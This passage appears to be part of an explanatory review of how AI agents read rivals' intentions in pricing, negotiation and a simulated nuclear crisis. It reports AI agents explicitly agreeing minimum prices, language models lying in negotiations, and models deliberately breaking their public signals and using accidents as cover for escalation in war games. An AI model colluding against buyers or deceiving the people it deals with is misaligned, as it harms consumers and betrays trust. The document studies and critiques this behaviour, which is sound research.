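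In Green and Porter's equilibrium, each firm can work out that the others have no reason to cheat and that the price probably fell by chance, so the price war isn't really the result of an attribution error. The firms punish each other anyway because, as with accidents in the prisoner's dilemma, cheating would be profitable if they excused every fall in price. An algorithm that believed its rival had cheated would start the same price war, so an observer couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it had misread the rival. Buyers benefit from the lower prices either way.

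### Language models as sellers

Q-learning algorithms need extensive training to learn to punish rivals' price cuts, whereas a language model's training data already includes text about price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market. They instructed the agents to seek long-run profit and did not suggest collusion. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high those prices were. The researchers identified concern about price wars as one reason for the high prices.

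A pricing agent that avoids a price war expects its rival to retaliate if it cuts prices, so it relies on a model of its opponent. That expectation could be wrong and never be tested. If two agents each believe the other would punish a price cut, both may keep their prices high even if neither would retaliate.

Models newer than GPT-4 behave similarly. In 2026, Anthropic placed three to eight of its agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete on price. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

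Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see everyone's prices on a public board, and they matched each other to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement. Identical sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price, close to what they pay for the goods. Stronger evidence would be a shared price well above 10, or retaliation against an agent that undercut it. Anthropic's short account gives no figures for either.

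The agents may have matched prices easily because they were so alike. Anthropic reports that copies of a model tend to make the same choices in similar situations. An agent that expects its rivals to reason as it does would be making a projection error with most sellers, but could be right about copies of itself. Companies that buy pricing agents from the same supplier might then coordinate without communicating, somewhat as Hansen's identical UCB algorithms did.

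*Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that collusion becomes harder to sustain as the number of firms grows, both in economic theory and in laboratory experiments with people. Anthropic nevertheless saw price matching in experiments with up to eight agents, whereas most studies of pricing algorithms use two sellers.

### When clearer signals hurt buyers

An intent signal can help sellers understand each other and leave their customers worse off. If the two sellers in the example could prove to each other that a slump had caused their lost sales, they would not need price wars, and the average price would rise from 4.72 to 5. Reliable price records would be enough proof, but an assurance would not, because a seller that had secretly cut its price could give the same one.

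In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers find better deals. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that publication had probably made it easier for the firms to avoid competing.

Signals can also help sellers agree on a higher price in the first place. A seller that raises its price alone loses customers until its rivals follow. It can avoid this by announcing the increase a month ahead and cancelling it if they don't announce the same. Algorithms may be able to do something similar by changing prices when few people are buying. Light and Wang cite evidence that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night. A brief increase then would lose few sales and still show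 rivals a higher price to match.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, so firms can legally reach the same high prices without one. If competing companies had negotiated minimum prices as Anthropic's agents did, they would appear to have made an illegal agreement. It would be much harder to challenge companies that merely watched a public board and matched each other's prices.

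Public announcements fall between these cases. In 1992, the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the company that ran their shared fare database. The department alleged that the airlines used fares with future start dates to propose increases to each other and withdrew the increases that rivals didn't match. The airlines settled and accepted limits on such announcements.

European Union law also prohibits "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. The European Commission raised this concern about container shipping companies that announced price increases weeks in advance. In 2016, it accepted commitments from 14 of them without ruling that they had broken the law. The companies promised to publish fuller prices, to announce them no more than 31 days ahead and to treat them as binding maximums. Customers can rely on a binding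 maximum when they plan, and it is less useful for testing rivals' reactions because a company can't raise its price if competitors announce a higher one.

Under these rules, authorities must decide whether companies communicated or coordinated, which is difficult when the companies' algorithms learned their behaviour. Authorities could instead examine a seller's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with different prices, given what its rivals charged. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a regulatory approach by Hartline and colleagues that builds on this idea. In the example, a seller has a regret of 3.1 a round when it and its rival both charge 5. Its regret is the same whether it fears retaliation or has misjudged its customers, so a regulator could detect the problem without establishing what the algorithm intended.

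But low regret doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Baek and colleagues describe a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which one seller uses a low-regret algorithm and the other sets prices to exploit it. Prices can rise above the competitive level without threats, because the second seller correctly predicts how the first will learn.

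## Bargaining agents that misjudge what the other side wants

Pricing algorithms have to guess a rival's intention from prices and sales, whereas agents that negotiate a contract can ask each other what they want. But each side has a reason to hide or exaggerate its goals, so a negotiating agent still has to judge from messages and offers which terms the other agent cares about and how much.

### How both sides can gain

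Suppose an employer and a job candidate negotiate salary and the amount of remote work. A low salary is worth 70 points to the employer, and a high one is worth 30 to the candidate. No remote work is worth 30 points to the employer, and a fully remote job is worth 70 to the candidate. On each issue, they can agree on either side's preferred outcome or meet halfway, which gives each side half the points it would get from its preferred outcome.

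| Deal | Employer | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 |
| Low salary, fully remote | 70 | 70 |
| Halfway on salary, fully remote | 35 | 85 |

A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. These deals form the Pareto frontier. Meeting halfway on both issues isn't on the frontier, even though it looks fair, because both sides would do better with a low salary and a fully remote job. The last deal in the table is on the frontier even though the employer does badly, so a Pareto-optimal deal can still be lopsided.

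Now suppose the employer also prefers a fully remote job, because it saves on office space. Remote work is then a compatible issue, meaning both sides want the same outcome. Every deal on the frontier includes fully remote work, whatever the salary. But if each side assumes the other wants the opposite, they may still settle on a half-remote job. The employer then loses 15 points and the candidate loses 35.

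Human negotiators often misjudge what the other side wants. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that most negotiators begin by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise within minutes, but a substantial number never noticed interests that were fully compatible. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on failures of this kind and noted that people sometimes accept the worse outcome even when they know both sides want the same thing.

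### Smooth negotiations, poor deals

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents do any better. They generated 40 job offers and supplier contracts, each with five issues and five possible outcomes per issue. The two sides gave different weights to two issues, so they could trade concessions on them. They wanted opposite outcomes on the third issue and the same outcome on the fourth, and neither side cared much about the fifth.

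Each agent received a private table that divided 100 points among the issues, and a minimum score below which it should walk away. The researchers had both tables, so they knew what each agent wanted and could score all 3,125 possible deals. They ran each scenario four times, swapping the two models' roles and either telling the agents to be honest about their priorities or allowing them to mislead.

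The agents reached a deal in 154 of the 160 negotiations (96.2%), after about six turns on average. Only one of those deals was Pareto optimal. The average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available, and 76.6% missed the best outcome on the compatible issue.

Li and colleagues compared these deals with ones picked at random from all those that both sides would accept. A random deal loses 24.1% of the joint value and misses the best outcome on the compatible issue 75.2% of the time. The negotiated deals therefore kept slightly more value overall but were not detectably better on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Deception wasn't the main cause of the lost value, since honest agents lost 19.5% and agents allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

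### Reading one's own priorities into the partner

To find out what could be learned from these conversations, Li and colleagues questioned a language model about fixed transcripts of them. In each of the 2,880 probes, they gave the model a transcript and a private point table, and in most they asked it to report the partner's priorities and minimum score. They changed one detail at a time to see what affected its answers.

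When the model read the negotiation from one negotiator's perspective, it correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. It recognised the compatible issue 36.9% of the time, and its estimates of the partner's minimum score were off by an average of 22.9 points. It was almost equally confident whether it was right or wrong about the top priority.

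For the projection test, the model read each transcript as an outsider with its own stake in similar deals. Its point table matched the partner's in one version and reversed the partner's priorities in the other. The transcript was identical in both, so a reader that relied only on the evidence would have given the same answer each time. The model identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched and 51.6% when they were reversed. Li and colleagues conclude that the model falls back on its own priorities when the transcript is ambiguous.

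The model did not rely on projection alone, which would have made it right every time with matching priorities and wrong every time with reversed ones. Most of the 15-point difference came from the matching table, since an outsider with an ordinary table scored 53.8%. This is probably because the two negotiators never had the same top priority, so one side's ordinary table already pointed to the wrong answer.

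An agent's own preferences can be reasonable evidence about another's if agents in similar positions tend to want similar things. But in a negotiation, the gains from trade come from the parties wanting different things. An employer that cares most about salary and assumes the candidate does too will fight over salary and may never discover how much salary the candidate would give up for remote work. Leaders who make the same mistake in a nuclear crisis could do far more harm than a bad contract would.

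Changing how the partner came across had less effect than changing the model's own priorities. Accuracy was 52.5% when the researchers rewrote the partner's messages in an assertive tone and 47.2% when they made them accommodating. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change how accurately the model identified the partner's top priority, but the senior label raised the model's estimate of the partner's minimum score by about one point.

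### Following the conversation but missing the preference

Li and colleagues also asked the model to take one negotiator's perspective and say what the partner believed that negotiator's top priority was. The model's answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, even though those beliefs were correct only 51.2% of the time.

An agent can correctly predict what the other side believes about its priorities even when that belief is wrong, because both sides read the same messages. Suppose an agent negotiating as a job candidate talks mostly about salary, although remote work matters more to it. The employer concludes that salary is the candidate's top priority. If asked what the employer believes, the candidate can look back at the conversation and also answer "salary".

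The 72.5% figure probably overstates how well two different agents would understand each other, because the same model answered for both sides and the figure partly measures how often its answers match each other. The model also seems to have overestimated how clearly each agent had communicated. According to its answers, the partner had identified the agent's real top priority in 68.8% of cases, but the partner had done so in only 51.2%.

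In the human experiments of *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers spotted compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. The model in Li and colleagues' study did about equally well whether it read as a negotiator or as an outsider, which is unsurprising because it was the same model reading the same text.

Li and colleagues do not name the two model families that negotiated, and a single model answered every probe, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the strongest current models. The scenarios were also artificial because each had one compatible issue by design and the agents never had to enforce a deal.

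Understanding the partner better was only weakly linked to better deals. When the researchers split the negotiations by how accurately the model had read the partners, the more accurate half captured the compatible issue in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8% in the other half. But the two halves lost similar shares of the joint value, 20.0% and 21.3%. An agent may therefore need to do more than read its partner accurately to negotiate well.

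### Knowing what the other side wants and using it

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side wanted, which removed most of the need for inference. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the model and the warranty. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B and, in a repeat of the experiments, on DeepSeek-R1, both open models from 2025.

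Informed agents received a list of what the other side considered critical, important or flexible. They also received advice on using it, such as never giving up something the other side values without getting something in return. The table shows the results for Qwen, with 100 negotiations in each row. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than walking away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal deal.

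| Who knows the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069 with Qwen and 0.070 with DeepSeek. The Qwen gain is too large to put down to chance. The seller's loss is less certain, because it was 0.044 with Qwen, which is less than twice the standard error, and only 0.016 with DeepSeek. But the seller did not benefit from the information with either model. Informing only the buyer made little difference to the buyer's score with either model.

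Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers, whose prompts listed the seller's preferences, scored above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means that every belief names one of the seller's top five preferences and gets its direction right. They could do this by repeating the list, so the score shows that they noticed the information but not that they could have inferred it. Agents without the list also did better than chance.

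The sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the item. Sellers that accepted the buyer's choice of model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price than those that got their own choice. The final price depended heavily on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

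The job negotiation shows how acting on correct information can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the two sides are heading for a halfway deal worth 50 points each when the employer learns how much the candidate values remote work. If the employer offers a fully remote job in exchange for a low salary, each side gets 70. If it offers the remote job and still agrees to a halfway salary, the candidate gets 85 and the employer only 35. This second deal raises the total from 100 to 120 points but leaves the employer with 15 fewer than the halfway deal. The car sellers' results follow the same pattern. When only the seller was informed, the combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.120, but the seller's own score fell.

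The instructions may have encouraged some of this generosity, since every agent was told that making a deal was important and that it should seriously consider reasonable offers. But buyers received the same instructions, so these can't fully explain why sellers gave away more. DeepSeek buyers were also accommodating, which suggests that buyers' behaviour depends more on the model.

Li and colleagues measured how well a model infers preferences from a conversation, while Cosentino and colleagues measured what agents do with preferences they have been given. An agent can fail at either step. In another experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, informing both sides still helped the pair as a whole, reducing the average distance to the Pareto frontier from 0.084 to 0.053. Improving inference could therefore recover some of the value that Li and colleagues' agents lost, but the agent with the better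 opponent model might not be the one that benefits.

### Why a give-and-ask plan did not help

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade. Before every offer, each agent had to write down something to give up, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two.

The plans did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed agents, the average distance to the Pareto frontier was 0.053 without plans and 0.058 with them. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, although chance could account for a change of that size in 100 negotiations. The seller's score rose slightly and the buyer's fell slightly. The plans produced no clear gain in efficiency with DeepSeek either.

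In one exchange, the buyer offered a down payment of 15% if the seller would allow $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller replied that it would include accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Each offer made sense as a trade, but the seller's plan undid the buyer's instead of building on it. The template made an agent plan its next offer without considering how the other side might answer or how it would then respond.

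Help that carries over from one round to the next may work better. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated several issues in a job offer. Some agents had one module that tracked what the partner seemed to want and another that set goals and tactics for each round. The table shows each pair's joint gain over walking away, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Negotiators | Without the modules | With the modules |
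|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Business students | 87.4% | – |

GPT-5 did better than the students without any help, so poor deals are not inevitable for language models. The modules helped weaker models most. The study used different models and scenarios from Cosentino and colleagues', so it doesn't prove that tracking and planning across rounds explain the better deals. Its scores also measure the joint gain of two copies of the same model, so a pair could score highly even if one agent gave everything away, as long as the other valued what it received.

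### When stating a guess helps

Li and colleagues suggest that projection might weaken if an agent had to write down a hypothesis about its partner before seeing its own point table. Quan and colleagues' spy game, which involves no bargaining, offers some evidence that explicit guesses can help. They studied attributional inference, which they divide into two steps. The agent first chooses the intention that best explains what others have said or done, then works out what follows from it.

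In this game, inferring a player's intention means inferring their role. Players work out whether they are the spy by comparing their secret word with the others' descriptions. After each round of descriptions, they vote one player out, and the spy wins by surviving until only two players remain.

In one game, five players had the words "Earl Grey tea" and the sixth had "Ceylon tea". The first five described a tea named after a British nobleman. The sixth agent, which did not try to infer anyone's role, described a tea from the island once called Ceylon. The other five voted it out. If it had noticed the mismatch, it could have given a description that fitted both teas, such as a drink often served with milk.

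Agents that guessed every player's role and used a theorem prover won 41 of their 240 games as the spy, or 17%. Those that guessed without the prover won 33, and those that didn't guess won 23. The difference between 23 and 33 could be due to chance. Each type also played only against the other two, so the weakest agents faced the strongest opponents, which exaggerates the gap.

Even the best spies usually gave themselves away. If everyone had voted at random, the spy would have survived to the last two in about a third of games. The game forbids false descriptions, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that reducing intention to two roles leaves out much of what matters in real interactions.

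An explicit guess probably helps more in the spy game than in bargaining because in the spy game it largely determines the next move. An agent that realises it is the spy knows to be vague. Similarly, GPT-5.4 may have nearly always chosen well in hide-and-seek when Xie and colleagues told it what its opponent believed because it had only two actions to choose from. In a negotiation over ten terms, an agent that knows what the other side wants must still plan a series of offers that depend on the replies.

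In driving, too, a model can understand the other side's intention but fail to act on it well. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tested language models in a text simulation where two cars meet at a junction without signals. The model has to infer from changes in speed whether the other car intends to go first or give way. Mistral Small 3.2 scored 92% for choosing manoeuvres that suited the other car's intention, but it completed only 58% of its crossings successfully. It often made the right decision but mistimed the crossing.

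Agents can also leave part of the inference to a statistical model. The method in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) estimates the other side's preferences by using Bayes' rule to combine its offers with clues from what it says. In negotiations among several agents, this method led to full agreement more often than asking a language model to infer the preferences directly.

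The method assumes that agents speak sincerely, but they often don't. Zhu and colleagues measured lie rates of about 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. A car seller could falsely claim to care a lot about a late delivery date, then agree to an early one in return for a higher price. A buyer that believed the claim would pay more for a concession the seller didn't mind making.

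## Signals, actions and accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated crisis in which language models led two rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model announced a move and privately chose its actual move, so it could lie about what it would do next. Each model had to guess its rival's intention, which here means the rival's next action and its rule for deciding when to escalate.

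Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have replaced all three since the paper appeared in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 was already out of date then, because its successor had come out months before the other two models, as the blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out.

### How a turn works

The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model met each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. One fictional state has more nuclear weapons and the other has a much larger army. On each turn, a leader chooses one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions, but Payne gave every action a hidden value. These are some of them:

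| Action | Hidden value |
|---|---|
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| Full-scale conventional assault | 80 |
| Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 |
| Nuclear demonstration, such as a test | 250 |
| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 |
| Several tactical nuclear strikes | 725 |
| Threaten major cities | 850 |
| Final nuclear warning | 950 |
| All-out nuclear war | 1000 |

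The state that takes the harsher action gains territory, so a state that holds back loses ground whenever its rival does not hold back. A lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither state had won outright by then, the state with more territory won.

In each turn, the model first reflects on the situation, including whether its rival keeps its word. It then forecasts the rival's next action. Finally, it publicly signals what it will do and privately chooses an action. Both sides decide at the same time. Each can see what the other signalled and did over the previous five turns, and gets a longer-lasting reminder of nuclear actions that went far beyond a signal.

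### Signals that nobody has to honour

States in the simulation can act differently from what they signal. Payne reports that actions matched signals about 70% of the time overall, where a match is any action within 50 points of the signal.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action was harsher | Action was milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
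| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. Below a value of 200, 84% of its actions matched its signals. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions were harsher than it had signalled, and above 500, 60% were. At least some of this mismatch was deliberate. In a summary for his university, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne quotes Claude explaining that its rival probably expected more restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit that mistake.

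According to Payne, Claude's rivals never adapted to this pattern, although it was visible in the record they received. They rated its signals highly credible 51% of the time and not credible only 8% of the time. One likely reason is that a rival judging Claude by its overall record was mostly judging its low-stakes behavior, since about three-quarters of Claude's actions must have been below 200 for its figures to be consistent. To spot the change, the rival had to compare Claude's behavior at low and high stakes, and five turns of history might contain only one kind.

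The pattern is probably less sharp than it looks in these figures. The hidden values are close together at the bottom of the scale and far apart higher up. A state that signals military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) has kept its word by Payne's measure, whereas one that signals a single tactical strike (450) and goes one step further (575) has not. Payne also seems to have sorted Claude's turns by the action it took, so a turn on which Claude signalled a nuclear strike and then held back would count as low-stakes.

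A signal's effect also depends on when the rival sees it. According to one appendix, signals become visible only on the next turn, together with the actions, while another describes them as a way to communicate before the actions are known. If the first is correct, the rival sees a false signal alongside the action it was meant to hide, so the signal can only affect what the rival expects later. Claude's honest signals at low stakes may therefore have misled its rivals more than its false ones did.

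### How well the models forecast each other

Payne compared each forecast with what the rival did. In the table, a positive bias means rivals tended to act more harshly than the model had forecast.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

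GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint from its rivals, and Gemini expected too much aggression. Payne suggests that Gemini's error may explain some of its own aggressive moves. The error could then compound, because rivals de-escalated in response to only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

Claude's average error was the smallest, at 85 points, but that is still more than the distance from a diplomatic protest to a full-scale assault. Its overall bias was close to zero because its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, but when it underestimated a rival, it did so by 172 points on average. The comparison between models is also rough, because they didn't all face the same opponents under the same conditions. Gemini played 10 of its 14 games with a deadline, while Claude played six games with one.

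### Restraint that looked like weakness

Deadlines produced some of the worst forecasts. In one 12-turn game over a disputed territory, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 and needed about one more point to win outright. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, which Claude took as a sign that its rival's resolve might be weakening. Claude added that desperation might override whatever was holding GPT-5.2 back, but it forecast only a nuclear demonstration, worth 250. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's major cities, worth 850, and won by knockout.

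Claude described its rival's past behavior accurately but misread the rule behind it. A state that always avoids extreme escalation and one that avoids it only while there is still time to recover behave identically until time runs out, so more evidence from the early turns would not have helped Claude tell them apart.

Suppose a losing state has a 5% chance of recovering on each turn that it holds back. It can also gamble at any time on a huge escalation, which wins the game 20% of the time and loses it otherwise. As long as there are turns left, the state should hold back, because it can still gamble later. On the last turn, holding back wins 5% of the time and gambling wins 20%, so it should gamble. The state switches from holding back to escalating without changing its goal or its decision rule. In the real game, Claude was so close to a knockout that turn 11 could have been GPT-5.2's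 last chance.

Claude made a similar error in a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits. Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals exactly for five turns in a row, and it forecast another conventional assault on the final turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that it was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and would otherwise face certain defeat.

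Payne concludes that the models could identify a danger without including it in their forecasts. The forecast format may partly explain this, because each model had to name a single action and say how confident it was. If Claude thought a demonstration was the most likely move and a threat to its cities was a serious possibility, it was correct to name the demonstration. A list of probabilities would have shown whether Claude had underestimated the risk or just couldn't report it in the required format.

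GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with deadlines. If deadlines had made no difference, the chance of all six wins falling in games with deadlines would have been about 3%. But the games with deadlines also used different stories. In one, the leaders were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, which might make a model escalate even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, but replies that each model behaved consistently across the stories. Payne also says GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike story when no deadline was enforced. This would be better evidence, but the paper's list of open-ended games doesn't include that story.

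Payne writes that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether the model did so deliberately. The reasons quoted from GPT-5.2 are about territory and time, which suggests that it had not built the reputation in order to exploit it, though its rivals would have been just as surprised if it had.

### Taking deception for poor self-control

On turn 7 of a game it lost badly, GPT-5.2 tried to explain why Claude kept escalating further than it had signaled. It concluded that Claude either failed to anticipate how others would interpret its choices or couldn't reliably control its own escalation. According to Payne, Claude exceeded its signals on purpose. Payne calls GPT-5.2's reading pure projection, because a model that valued consistency and restraint could not imagine a rival choosing to break its word.

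That is plausible but hard to establish from one passage. The simulation included accidents that pushed states' actions beyond what they had signaled, so a loss of control was a reasonable hypothesis. A briefing given to one of the two states also described its rival's leader as erratic. To isolate projection, a researcher would have to change GPT-5.2's own priorities while keeping Claude's record the same, much as Li and colleagues did with negotiation transcripts. Models could also consider both explanations. One wrote that a rival's mismatched signals suggested either deliberate deception or poor impulse control, and decided to assume deception.

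Whether Claude was deceptive or careless, its record gave GPT-5.2 a reason to expect actions harsher than its signals. The distinction matters more for choosing a response than for predicting Claude's actions, since reassurance might calm a careless rival but would encourage a deceptive one.

### Accidents that nobody explained

An action worth 125 or more has a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of going wrong, depending on how high the model itself rated the risk of miscalculation. When an action goes wrong, this execution noise always makes it one to three steps harsher. The state that acted learns that this was an accident, but its rival sees only the harsher action.

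There were 46 accidents, with at least one in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their rivals about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation was unintended. Some expected to benefit from the confusion. Claude wrote that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to take advantage of looking more reckless than it was.

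Payne suggests that the models either found ambiguity useful or were not good at this sort of communication. They also had no way to prove that an escalation was accidental. A state's record might have made an apology more believable, as it did for the German soldier in Au and Nau's story. GPT-5.2 often had such a record in open-ended games, so staying silent probably hurt it more than it hurt Claude.

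Rivals blamed states for their accidents. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was consistently biased towards escalation and that its signals were unreliable. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns, and that this proved it was willing to break international norms. Payne describes these readings as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances.

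Gemini's reading is a poor example of this error. As in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the right conclusion depends on how often actions go wrong. Even at the highest accident rate, four or more accidents in five turns would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Claude had almost certainly escalated on purpose at least once, so Gemini was probably right about Claude even though it misread one move.

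Accidents also make the figures on deception harder to interpret. In at least one game, Payne's record of signals and actions gives the action as changed by an accident. If every record does this, some broken signals were accidents. The models' actions exceeded their signals roughly 105 times, so the 46 accidents could account for as many as four in ten of these. But accidents can't explain every case involving Claude. In one game, it signalled a nuclear deployment (175) and its recorded action was far higher (850). An accident adds at most three steps, so Claude must have chosen at least a tactical nuclear strike.

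### Who chose all-out war

Three actions reached the level of all-out nuclear war, and Payne's paper gives conflicting accounts of how one of them happened. In a game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and predicted an all-out conventional war, but the simulation recorded an all-out nuclear attack by GPT-5.2.

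According to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes, worth 725, and an accident raised them to 1000. According to a footnote to the same passage, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text is more likely right, because GPT-5.2's explanation describes strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Payne also writes in the university summary that all-out attacks happened "a couple of times by accident" and once by choice. The other accident turned a final warning by GPT-5.2 into all-out war, and Gemini launched the deliberate attack. In the 20-turn game, Gemini's forecast would have been far too low even without the accident.

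A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that the simulation's accident rule can only escalate a crisis and that it caused two of the three worst outcomes. Both games ended immediately, so neither side could explain or respond. The post also argues that Payne's charts count accidents as the models' own actions. Payne repeatedly states that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but also writes that, unlike Claude, it "proved willing" to go that far.

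Luck may account for much of that contrast. Payne counts ten occasions on which Claude reached exactly 850, two steps below all-out war. If the accident rate was 10% each time, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, Claude would have had about an even chance of getting through all ten without an accidental all-out war. The two models' choices differed less than their outcomes, since Claude stopped at threatening cities and GPT-5.2 stopped one step higher.

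### Credibility that invites aggression

Theories of deterrence usually assume that leaders benefit when rivals believe them. GPT-5.2's rivals rated it highly credible 51% of the time on following through on its stated aims, more often than either of the other models. But in open-ended games, they believed it would hold back, so they escalated. Payne calls this credibility for passivity.

GPT-5.2 issued 241 conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), compared with 34 from Claude. In one game, after Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon, GPT-5.2 promised "appropriate measures" against further advances, but its only action was to announce that it was considering using nuclear weapons. Claude didn't believe the threat and pressed on. Rivals de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. Payne doesn't report how often rivals de-escalated without being threatened,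 so it is unclear whether the threats had any effect.

The games between copies of the same model show that mutual credibility can accompany both fast and slow escalation.

| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two copies of Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

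Payne describes the Claude game as a "credibility trap", in which each side believed the other's threats and escalated instead of backing down. But the copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The copies of Gemini distrusted each other and escalated quickly anyway. There was only one game of each kind, each with a different crisis, so the table can't establish that credibility speeds up a conflict. It does count against the idea that credibility is enough to prevent one, since believing a rival helps only if the rival's planned actions are acceptable to the other side.

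The economist Thomas Schelling argued that leaders can make threats credible by limiting their own future options. The models had no way to do that. They could only build up a track record, and keeping promises on earlier turns didn't commit them to keeping promises on later ones.

### What the models already knew about their rivals

Payne made the president of one state cautious and concerned about image, and the premier of the other cunning and unpredictable. Each side also received an intelligence report on its rival, so some of the models' apparent skill at reading a rival may have come from the prompt. Payne says the models' assessments of each other "emerged organically" and quotes GPT-5.2 describing Gemini as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. The intelligence report on the premier contains nearly the same words.

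The assigned roles may also have shaped how the models described themselves. Gemini often called its unpredictability a deliberate tool, and Payne treats this as a trait of the model. But Claude, when it played the premier, also wrote about using its reputation for unpredictability to keep its rival guessing.

Payne replies to the charge of priming that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style in each role. Models given identical profiles also played very differently. This is a good answer to the claim that the roles determined what the models did, but it doesn't show that a model worked out its rival's character from the rival's actions. Changing the intelligence reports while keeping the rival's moves the same would test that directly.

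Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. *Trigger-Happy AI?* adds that the scoring gave no points for making peace, which may be why no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The scoring also meant that treating a restrained rival as weak often won, though it might not in a real crisis. All the games were in English, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

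Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about human leaders. Payne's practical concern is also the models. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that nobody is handing chatbots the keys to missile silos, but that they already advise human strategists.

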